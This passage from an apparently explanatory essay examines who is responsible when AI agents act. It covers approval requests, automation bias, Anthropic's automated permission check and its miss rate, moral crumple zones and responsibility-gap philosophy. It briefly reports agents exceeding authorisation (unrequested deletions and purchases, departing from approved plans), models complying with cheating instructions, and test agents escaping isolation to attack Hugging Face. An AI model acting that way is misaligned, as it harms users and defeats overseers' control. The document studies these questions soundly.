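Approval rates also leave out much of what supervisors do. More than half of the developers in the same survey watched the AI agent's output and stepped in when needed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes oversight as a set of changing practices, from setting up the agent to checking its results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt more often. So someone who clicks yes without reading may still be in charge of the work.

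That defence works only for mistakes that people notice in time. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate ways in which AI agents fail their users. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, either. Of the failures reported in the Reddit complaints the researchers collected, 11.5% were departures from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had agreed to.

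### Automation bias

Psychologists studied this kind of deference long before AI agents existed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. Refusing an agent's permission request similarly takes more effort than approving it with one click, because the person has to work out what to do instead.

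*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. This suggests that Anthropic's paid testers may have been more careless than professionals working on their own systems. But in the survey of developers, the people with the most at stake reported more approvals without close review. None of this research includes a test like Anthropic's on people doing their own work.

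### Who authorises what an automated check lets through

Anthropic concluded that a person should no longer have to approve each action. On 14 August 2026, the automated check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, the company announced that the check would become the default in most of its Claude apps a week later, on the same plans, and would allow safe actions and block risky ones. Users can switch back to manual approval. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

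Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post, explains how the check handles the kind of action that could cause real damage:

1. It reads the user's messages and the AI agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk it round.
2. It works out what the action would actually do, and compares this with a list of things to block, such as irreversible deletion or sending data to outsiders.
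3. It asks whether an exception applies, and whether the user authorised this particular action. Anything the AI agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.
4. If it blocks the action, the AI agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

A user who tells an AI agent to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a program's code) hasn't authorised it to delete a batch of them.

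In the same post, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, the user had approved a similar action earlier but not this one. Mira's partnership had the same kind of dispute over scope, but here a program settles it in a moment, usually without anyone hearing about it.

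The check can't authorise the actions it lets through, any more than one AI agent can authorise another. At best, it predicts what the user has authorised. The authority comes from the user's instruction, so when the prediction is wrong, the action is permitted but unauthorised, like Operator's egg purchase, however confident the prediction was.

Users who chose the check and know roughly what it blocks do seem to authorise it as a standing rule when they leave it switched on. The argument is much weaker for users who only received a notice about a new default, since they probably haven't read the rule they adopted. Anthropic wrote that rule and decided who would get it, so the company now has more to explain when a harmful action goes through, because it can't point to a user's click approving the action.

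The change does at least make the record more accurate, because "the automated check allowed this" is true and "approved by the user" often suggested a decision that nobody had made.

The check may also produce better results than manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the check. But another model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own settings, so different kinds of work could explain some of the gap. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably worse than manual approval for people who carefully read every request, and it still recommends human review where mistakes would do the most damage.

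### The moral crumple zone

If approvals show so little about what people decided, those who gave them may get more blame than they deserve. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system rather than the person.

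Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was still full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But managers had known for weeks about the filter problems that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running.

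Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that they got the blame while little of it went to the people who had designed the control room or cut corners on maintenance. She makes the same argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and about the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

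A person who approves an AI agent's actions could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for harm they had little control over. The log shows their name beside the harmful action, but not the names of the people who decided how many approval requests to send and what each one would show. A company could even keep the approval step mainly so that the approver takes the blame. Elish notes that crumple zones can arise by accident or by intention, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

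Her cases show how reporters and investigators described particular accidents, not how people generally assign blame. Experiments on that give mixed results, but when a person and a machine share control, people seem inclined to blame the person. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, studied cars that drive themselves but require the driver to take over at once if something fails. Observers blamed the drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided.

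People sometimes blame a machine driving alone more than a human driver who makes the same mistake. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* reports this result from an experiment in which 198 people read stories about driving mistakes that led to crashes. Other experiments have had mixed results. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one in which people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it, and blamed the designers as well.

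The finding about shared control is the most relevant one here, because an approval request is a form of shared control. If the pattern carries over from cars to AI agents, which none of these studies tested, adding an approval step could shift blame towards users without giving them much more influence over what happens. The experiments don't show, however, that people always blame humans rather than machines.

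### Delegating so as not to have to say it

Some people may fail to notice what they approve, while others may leave the details to software because they would rather not spell them out. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this second possibility.

Participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported each result, earning from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Nobody could check an individual report, so they could earn more by lying. In one experiment with 597 people, some reported the rolls themselves and others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

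| How people reported | What they had to do | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Report each roll | 95% |
| Through rules | State which number the machine should report for each roll | About 75% |
| Through examples | Choose one of three sets of sample reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

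A second experiment with 801 people let participants choose whether to delegate at all. About half did, and their results were nearly the same.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's moral discomfort with lying. Someone who writes the rule "if I roll a two, report a six" has to spell out the lie, whereas turning a dial towards profit gets the same result without stating it.

The 15% figure needs some care because anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat, and some of them may have seen this as a harmless compromise. The main results still held when measured by the reported numbers themselves.

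People also don't usually instruct AI agents with a dial. In a further experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and by their own account only about a quarter asked for any cheating. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. About half of the human agents refused instructions to cheat fully, although they were paid to obey, while the language models mostly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models have since replaced those tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so today's compliance rates may differ.

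Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that players cooperated more when they delegated in a game about avoiding a shared loss. But the die-roll experiments make it difficult to treat a vague instruction as proof of innocence. If Mira had told her AI agent to "get the storeroom costs down, whatever it takes" and it had sent the supplier false complaints to obtain refunds, she could truthfully say that she never asked for lies. Her partner could fairly ask whether she had kept the instruction vague so that she could say that. A human purchasing manager might also have refused to send the complaints, and by using software Mira loses the chance that another person will refuse.

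### Who is at fault for a careless approval

The earlier argument that an approved action is the approver's own applies only if the approver understood the action, or at least had a fair chance to, and could have refused. Both conditions usually hold for a single request. In Anthropic's study, the "no" button worked, and 143 people used it. The conditions are harder to meet across many requests, and Anthropic writes that developers are asked to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day. Mira could carefully read any one of 200 requests, but not all 200 while also running a clinic.

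On one reading, a careless approval is still the approver's fault. Nobody forced Mira to click. If she has stopped reading the requests, she probably knows it, and she could give the AI agent smaller tasks, keep it away from the clinic's money, or stop using it. Her fault then lies more in her earlier decision to carry on as before than in the two-hundredth click. The developers who knew about security problems and still approved actions without close review fit this description. Saying that most people do the same is a weak excuse, since speeding is careless even when most drivers do it.

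On the other reading, the fault lies with the designer who made careful approval impractical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that decades of research have shown how to design systems around human needs, while developers of AI agents mostly measure speed, accuracy and the amount of work done. It argues that a human reviewer is a meaningful safeguard only "if the human can independently see into the loop". Designers decide how often the software asks and what each request shows, and both seem to affect whether people look. Designers also can't claim to be surprised, because Anthropic's earlier post, written when asking was still the default, reported that users accepted 93% of requests and described how they stop paying attention.

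This second reading goes too far if it excuses everyone who clicked without looking. Most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so a designer who sends fewer requests still can't count on people to read them. Some approvers also have less choice than Mira. The Amazon engineers had a weekly target for using AI tools and could not simply stop using them, so their employer shares the fault for what they let through.

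Both readings can be right, and how much each party has to answer for depends on the case. In version 1, Mira faced a single request that showed a large total, and if she didn't read it, that is mostly her carelessness. If the same order had been the sixtieth request that morning, in the same format as 59 trivial ones, the deployer would have far more to answer for. It would also have a weak case for refusing her a refund because she had clicked yes, since it would know that most people click yes to almost anything by that point.

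## Whether anyone is morally responsible when no one foresaw the action

In version 2 of the glove order, no one clicked to approve the purchases. Mira's AI agent placed ten orders for gloves the clinic couldn't use, and neither she, the deployer, nor the developer knew that it would. Some philosophers hold that no one may be morally responsible in such a case, however much the people affected want someone to be. Critics reply that this argument sets too high a standard for foresight, or that it focuses on the wrong kind of responsibility.

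### Control and knowledge

Suppose Rosa cooks a stew with peanuts in it, and a guest with a peanut allergy falls ill. If she knew about the peanuts and the allergy and served it anyway, she is to blame. If the peanuts were in a sauce that her supplier had mislabeled, she controlled what she served but didn't know it contained peanuts. If she knew the danger and told her assistant to throw the stew away, but he secretly served it, she didn't control what the guest ate. And if the guest had mentioned his allergy in the booking and Rosa never read it, she didn't know about the allergy but should have, so her ignorance doesn't excuse her.

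*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) gives three conditions for blame that fit these cases. The person must be a moral agent, someone able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They must have done the action or caused the result. And they must have known, or should have known, that it was wrong or would have unacceptable consequences. Philosophers disagree about the details but mostly accept that blame requires all three.

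Responsibility for what an ordinary machine does is usually easy to assign. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains that an operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Sometimes nobody is responsible for a loss, and this was true before AI agents. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody should blame the technician or anyone else, and that society shares the loss.

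### How the gap argument works

Matthias then imagines a Mars vehicle that learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on information it had gathered after landing.

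His second, more everyday example is an office tower whose lifts learn from the traffic in the building. One lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Software that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the manufacturer can't eliminate them all without stopping it from learning.

In his account, programmers lose control gradually. Someone who writes every instruction can find the faulty line and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that nobody can simply read, so its maker has to test it and infer the rest. If it keeps learning in use, the tests go out of date. If it acts far from its maker, the damage may be done before the maker finds out.

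Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons. The two can be combined like this:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and foresaw it, or should have foreseen it.
2. No human had both enough control and enough foresight over what the learning system did.
3. The system itself cannot be morally responsible.
4. Therefore no one is morally responsible for the harm.

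This shows only that responsibility is absent, whereas a responsibility gap also requires that someone ought to be responsible. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) points out that nobody speaks of a responsibility gap in the movements of the planets, because nobody expects a person to be responsible for them. Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility our theories let us assign and how much we firmly intuit that we should assign. A storm that destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution leaves no gap, even if the owner would like someone to blame.

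### A bombing and a glove order

Sparrow imagines a pilotless aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The system had detected the surrender and had a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime and rejects each candidate.

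The programmers of an autonomous weapon are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The more autonomous it is, the more it can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon, as officers do when they fire artillery that may land off target. Sparrow accepts that comparison for the autonomous weapons of his day, but he thinks that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for the choice. We can't hold the machine responsible either, because we would have to be able to punish it, and punishment requires a kind of suffering that we would take seriously.

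Sparrow also argues that someone has to be responsible for killing in war, because enemies are owed at least that much respect and their grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias starts from similar premises but thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so morality and law will have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

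The argument is much weaker in the case of the gloves. Mira could not have foreseen these ten orders, but she had some control over them. She could have set a monthly limit, and if the first boxes arrived before the later orders went out, someone at the clinic could have noticed. The deployer had even less excuse for being surprised. If the software kept reordering because the wrong gloves never raised the stock count, careful testing might well have caught this ordinary programming fault.

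It is also less obvious that anyone has to be to blame for the gloves. Mira and her partner might accept that the gloves were bad luck and argue only about the bill, but few people would accept that the bombing of the surrendering soldiers was bad luck. Yet the people behind the bombing may have foreseen as little as the people behind the gloves. People seem to want a culprit more when the harm is greater, which is understandable but doesn't show that there is one.

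AI agents also differ from the machines in both papers. A language model usually doesn't change its internal numbers while it works, although the web pages and stock lists it reads affect what it does next. Unlike Sparrow's aircraft, it doesn't clearly have ends of its own. In a later article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow wrote that the debate gets interesting in the middle, where a weapon is too complex to treat as an elaborate landmine but doesn't amount to human-level AI. Many of today's AI agents are probably in that middle range.

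### Foreseeing the kind of harm

A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is responsible even though he didn't know it would happen, because he could foresee that kind of accident. If being able to foresee the kind of harm is also enough to make people responsible for what AI agents do, the second premise is false in many cases. Mira could foresee that software with access to the clinic's money might buy the wrong thing. When OpenAI tested the AI agents that later attacked Hugging Face, it put them in an environment meant to isolate them, which suggests that people there had foreseen that the agents might escape, even if nobody predicted this particular escape.

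Matthias anticipated the reply. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without warning buyers of the dangers, but calls this "a different point" from responsibility for what one lift did on one day. He also argues that statistical foresight doesn't help settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will work.

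The second answer is weak. Nobody has a guarantee about anything they do, and the racing driver has only a statistical idea of the danger. Responsibility depends on whether the risk was reasonable to take. Matthias's example of a program that detects lung cancer shows this better. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted that it would wrongly alarm some healthy patients. It was meant for places with no experienced pathologist. If using the program was the best available choice and everyone knew its limits, a false alarm harms the patient without anyone having done wrong.

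Someone who foresaw the kind of harm therefore took a risk, but whether they should have taken it is a separate question. Simpson and Müller address this question in a reply to Sparrow about killer robots, where they argue that responsibility can be assigned as it is for other technology, by asking what level of failure is tolerable. They think that even some malfunctions in the use of lethal force could be permissible, though they admit that this depends on a view about imposing risks that not everyone shares.

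Sparrow would object that something other than the officer made the choice, and that this matters more than unpredictability. An autonomous weapon might even hit the intended target more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. The objection is serious if the system has purposes of its own, as he stipulates. If it doesn't, the comparison with artillery still holds, and the officer is responsible for the risk of firing.

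### Blame for letting the system act

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he can still be to blame for the accident because he had control earlier, when he could have stayed out of the car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this indirect blame. They extend it to cases in which someone else made the earlier mistake. If engineers negligently release a self-driving car and it injures someone, they may be to blame even though none of them was near the road.

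Releasing a system nobody can predict may itself be blameworthy. A company that gives an untested AI agent access to thousands of customers' bank accounts can't excuse itself by saying it had no idea what the agent would do, since that was a reason not to release it.

Sparrow's best analogy can be used against him. He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't control but are too young to be responsible for them. When an army of child soldiers kills civilians, he writes, no one is responsible for the deaths. But most people would surely blame the commander who armed the children, and blame him partly for those deaths, because he knew that children would make terrible decisions with guns and armed them anyway.

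Those who believe in responsibility gaps can reasonably reply that indirect blame may be too small. An engineer who skipped one test out of fifty was only mildly careless, and if the result is a massacre, blaming her for that carelessness seems to leave most of the harm unaccounted for. An engineer whose car kills someone is also no more at fault than an equally careless colleague whose car happens to harm no one. Da Silva's definition of a gap covers this case because it requires only that the blame falls short, not that nobody is to blame.

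Sometimes there may be no earlier fault either. The tests were thorough, the buyers knew the risks, the benefits justified those risks, and something happened that no sensible person had thought of. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call this an accident. They compare it to a sober and careful driver who crashes because the sun shines in her eyes, and who isn't guilty even if the result is terrible.

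In an army, the people who could have prevented a death have a known order of rank. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that this chain of command settles who is responsible for autonomous weapons. Generals decide which weapons to use and under what rules, and officers decide where to send them. The deployer, the developer and Mira have no such ranking, and each can plausibly think that another was supposed to check.

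### Tracking and tracing

If the second premise is true of some systems, engineers might avoid building them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) gives two conditions that a system must meet to remain under human control. It derives them from "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will. Roughly, people have this kind of control when they can recognise reasons and act on them.

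The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. In version 2, Mira's reason for buying gloves was that staff needed gloves they could use. The orders didn't track this reason, because they would have continued however many useless boxes piled up. An AI agent that checked each delivery against the clinic's usual gloves, and stopped ordering when they didn't match, would have tracked her reason even if it never asked her anything. Sparrow's aircraft fails the condition completely, because it recognised that the soldiers were surrendering and bombed them anyway.

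The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can always be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. Mira doesn't know how the software counts stock, and the deployer's engineers, who do, don't know the clinic. If nobody understands both the software and the clinic well enough, the system fails the condition even though Mira's name is on every order.

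These conditions are helpful because they don't equate control with approving each action. A person can approve every order and still control very little, as the studies of approval requests showed. But it can be hard to say whose reasons the system should track when they conflict, as when the deployer might earn a commission on each order while Mira wants fewer orders. The conditions are also requirements for good design, so they don't settle who is responsible once a badly designed system has caused harm. The obvious answer is whoever released it knowing that it failed the conditions, or without bothering to check. This is indirect blame again, but the conditions give a clearer standard for judging it.

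### Whether the idea of a gap makes sense

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further than most critics and argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. They say that a gap would require two things to be true: an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, and it is impossible to blame any human for it. Their argument against this combination runs as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
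2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it.

If the software can't take the blame and no human can either, blame was never fitting.

The second step needs the most support. Suppose a stranger pulls a child from a river and dies before anyone can thank him. It seems natural to say that the parents have every reason to thank him, and that it's sad they can't. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would have to say that this reason ended when he died. They could add that he at least existed, whereas in a responsibility gap there was never anyone to blame.

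Even if the argument works, it rules out gaps under only one definition. Da Silva defines a gap as a conflict between our theories and our intuitions, and such conflicts are common. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge in a footnote that other definitions are useful too. So their argument doesn't by itself show that the relatives of Sparrow's soldiers are wrong to look for someone responsible.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do explain why people look for someone to blame. Sparrow writes that a human who had bombed the soldiers would immediately face a war crimes charge, and they think this comparison misleads him. They compare an artificial agent without moral understanding to a young child, and nobody thinks something is missing when a young child escapes blame. That is right about the child, but people would think something was missing if adults who left a child alone with a loaded gun escaped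 blame, so the comparison shifts our attention to the adults.

They prefer to talk about control gaps. An agent has a control gap when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it lacks moral understanding, should imitate. The drunk driver has one, and so does an AI agent that can spend thousands of euros but has nothing like the judgement of a sensible purchasing employee. Such gaps are wrong because they put other people at unacceptable risk. Designers, manufacturers and regulators therefore have a duty to prevent or close them, even if no harm has yet occurred. The acceptable level of risk depends on the kind of agent, and they suggest that we may tolerate less from machines than from people.

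This is an improvement in practice because it gives Mira's deployer something to do before the next order, such as stopping the software when it orders the same product for a third time even though the stock hasn't gone up. The drawback is that if everyone did their duty and the harm still happened, nobody is to blame, and many victims will dislike that answer.

### Many people responsible at once

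Kiener agrees that AI raises a serious problem but thinks it's the opposite of a responsibility gap. He builds his case on a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Nobody should blame the driver, but people would rightly be appalled if he told the parents that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

What he owes them, according to Kiener, is an answer. They can demand that he explain what happened, acknowledge his part in it and assure them that he took care. "I did my best, but it was beyond my control" may be enough. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, and proposes that two conditions suffice for it:

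1. The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. The person had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

Neither condition requires fault, or foresight of the particular harm. Kiener supports this with an idea from John Gardner. If someone fails to do what they had reason to do, even justifiably, they still have a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting anyone, and the next best thing he can do now is answer the parents.

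Kiener's view is controversial. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument. Still, if the driver owes nothing, it is hard to explain why people react badly when he shrugs and walks off.

Many people can meet the two conditions in cases involving AI. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, buys fuel-efficient tyres with less grip on wet surfaces. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, since here too one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. The size of each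 person's contribution may affect how strong their duty to answer is and who should be asked first.

In version 2, the deployer, the developer and Mira would all owe an answer, because each helped bring about the orders and should have guarded against unwanted purchases. The first premise of the gap argument is false for this kind of responsibility, because answerability doesn't require the foresight specified in that premise.

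Kiener describes a dilemma that arises when many people are responsible. Holding them all to account isn't feasible, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The problem looks worse for a widely used AI agent. A developer whose model handles a million tasks a day would owe a million customers an answer whenever something small went wrong, and those answers would probably be generic.

Gap theorists can also reply that none of this is blame. Da Silva reports that Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, including one in culpability and one in the public's ability to obtain reasons for actions. Better explanations might give the public those reasons without closing the culpability gap. For example, the relatives of the bombed soldiers could receive explanations from thirty engineers and still think that someone should be to blame.

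Kiener responds by asking what the blame would be for. He sees no need for more if a fair system makes people answer and an investigation finds no fault. If the investigation does find fault, blame can follow. He seems right that the investigation should come first. But besides information and respect, people may want someone to suffer for what happened, and even honest answers won't satisfy that desire.

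### The problem of many hands

People had trouble finding the person responsible in large organisations long before AI agents existed. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to government decisions that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" (quoted in Da Silva). He called this the problem of many hands. His remedy was to keep asking what each official did and knew, rather than blame only the person at the top or the government as a whole.

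One example is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, with poor checks and management. Many people had each been a little careless, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault.

An outcome can occur even when nobody favours it. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a firm whose three-member committee must decide whether to cut everyone's pay to fund a safety measure. The committee will approve the cut only if a majority says yes to each of three questions.

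| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the pay cut bearable? | In favour overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A three-member group can approve a cut that every member opposes if it decides by voting on separate questions and each passes two to one. An AI agent's order can go through in a similar way. One company's software checks the seller, another's the spending limit, and a third's the stock count. The order passes all three checks, though nobody who could see the whole order would want it.

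Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the AI responsibility gap is one of two older problems. The gap depends on a failure of the control condition, so which problem it is depends on what kind of agent the AI is. If the AI is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it as we understand a responsible collective, such as a company. If it can't bear responsibility, even if it is a moral agent in some weaker sense, only humans can be responsible, and the difficulty is identifying which of the many people involved are. On this view, the new features of AI are that people are now responsible for huge collections of data and the criteria used in training, and that AI systems are more numerous and widespread than other technologies.

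This fits most AI agents well. Version 2 involves at least three parties, each with part of the control and part of the knowledge. One careful person with all of that control and knowledge would probably have stopped the orders after the first delivery.

But the reduction can't be complete. Suppose a hobbyist collects her own data, trains a small robot, and runs it alone in her garden, where it learns to do something harmful that she had no reason to expect. Nobody else contributed, yet Matthias's argument applies just as it did to the Mars vehicle. The problem of many hands can also arise without a machine that learns, as it did in the ferry case. The two problems often occur together, but making each contributor's task clear would help with many hands and do little in the hobbyist's case.

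### Wanting to punish, and preferring not to be responsible

In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap" that arises when machines cause serious harm. People will want to punish someone, but the machine is not a fitting target and the humans behind it may not deserve punishment. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* sets out a related objection to military robots, that there would be no appropriate target for punishment after a robot caused harm.

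Da Silva usefully distinguishes a retribution gap from a responsibility gap. A retribution gap can exist because people are angry, even if everyone agrees that the harm was an accident. That anger can be dangerous, because people who insist on punishing someone will most likely punish whoever was nearest to the harm, which is how moral crumple zones arise. If the public learned to accept some harms as accidents, it would be less likely to punish innocent people, though it might also let careless companies off too easily.

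Danaher later argued, in a 2022 article, that a gap is sometimes welcome. Kiener cites the article among the works denying that gaps are always a problem. Some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs or harms someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it must fail one of them, and may feel guilty for years. Giving the choice to a machine could spare her that guilt. Danaher argued that we should weigh this relief against what we lose, and not assume that more human responsibility is always better.

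The relief seems real, but people still made the tragic choice. Someone at the hospital decided that software would rank the patients, and someone decided whether age should count. They chose in advance, for patients they would never meet. That may be easier to bear, and perhaps fairer, but the family of the patient who died can still ask why the rule was written as it was.

Worse, someone could delegate a decision precisely to avoid answering for it, as some participants in the die-roll experiments may have done when they set a dial towards profit. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that this can't work, because a person who sets up a machine to escape blame is to blame for doing so. That is true if others can find out why the person did it, but in practice a vague instruction leaves little evidence of motive.

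Matthias has come to stress power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that nobody can close the gap without taking on big technology firms such as Google and Apple, as well as rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This is a different problem from the one he described in 2004. In that example, the maker of the lifts could not be justly blamed because it lacked control, whereas a rich company that ignores the rules has control but doesn't face the consequences.

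### What divides the camps, and what an approval would change

Much of the dispute is about how closely a person's foresight must match what happened. If Mira or the deployer had to foresee these ten orders to be responsible, the second premise is true and the gap argument succeeds. If foreseeing unwanted purchases was enough, the premise is false. Our judgements about the racing driver and the peanut stew support the looser standard, at least for familiar kinds of harm. They give less guidance about an AI agent that causes a kind of harm nobody had imagined.

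The camps also mean different things by "responsible". Matthias mentions both being able to explain one's intentions and being open to praise or resentment, but his argument against holding people responsible is strongest for the second sense. Kiener's lorry driver is not open to resentment but still owes an explanation. One can consistently hold that nobody is to blame for an AI agent's action but that several people must answer for it. That seems to describe most everyday harms, including the gloves case, better than saying that nobody is responsible in any sense or that one person is to blame.

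They disagree most about cases where everyone took reasonable care and the harm was terrible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks see an accident, Kiener thinks many people owe an answer, and Sparrow sees a reason not to use the machine at all. More facts about the machine wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about what the victims are owed. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest instead that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance.

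A recorded approval can affect whether the second premise holds. In version 1, Mira saw the whole order and could have refused it, so she controlled that purchase and knew, or could have known, what it was. There is therefore no responsibility gap, even though she hadn't foreseen that the software would propose these gloves. In version 2, the record contains only her instruction and her limit. It shows that she gave the software discretion, but not whether she should have foreseen how the software would use it.

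Sparrow thought requiring human approval for every decision to use lethal force would avoid his problem for some time. He doubted this arrangement would last, because battles would become too fast for people and links to human operators would be easy to attack. Matthias similarly argued that nobody would need the cancer program if an expert were available to check every diagnosis.

Even when there is time to approve an action, the approver may depend on the software for the facts. Sparrow describes fighter pilots whose screens show icons marking each aircraft as friend or foe, based on an AI system's reading of the radar. A pilot who fires because of a wrong icon makes the final decision and controls the shot but, like Rosa with the mislabelled sauce, doesn't know the fact that matters. A record of the click would prove that the pilot fired, but wouldn't show who should have known that the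 icon was wrong.

Other records might do more than an approval to settle whether the deployer could have foreseen Mira's ten orders. If its files contained 30 earlier complaints about AI agents that kept reordering the same product, it could no longer claim that the orders were unforeseeable. If they showed thorough tests and no complaints, its claim to have been unlucky would be much stronger.

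## Taking responsibility for an action one did not choose

After the ten orders in version 2, Mira might tell her partner, "I didn't choose these gloves, but they're mine to sort out. Ask me anything you like, and I'll ring the supplier." She would be making a commitment, much as people do when they promise something. Philosophers discuss taking responsibility in this way for accidents, historical injustices and other people's actions, and *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility* (Boll, 2024) lists the results of AI alongside these. They disagree about whether saying such words can make someone answerable for a harm they didn't have to answer for before.

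### The lorry driver

In an example from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something about it that a bystander won't, even a passenger who saw it all from the next seat. Williams called this agent-regret, where the "agent" is the human who acted. The driver may try to make amends. His friends will rightly tell him it wasn't his fault, but they would think less of him if he agreed too quickly.

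*Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) describes agent-regret as something like self-reproach in a driver who was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed. This is puzzling because such a driver has nothing to reproach himself for.

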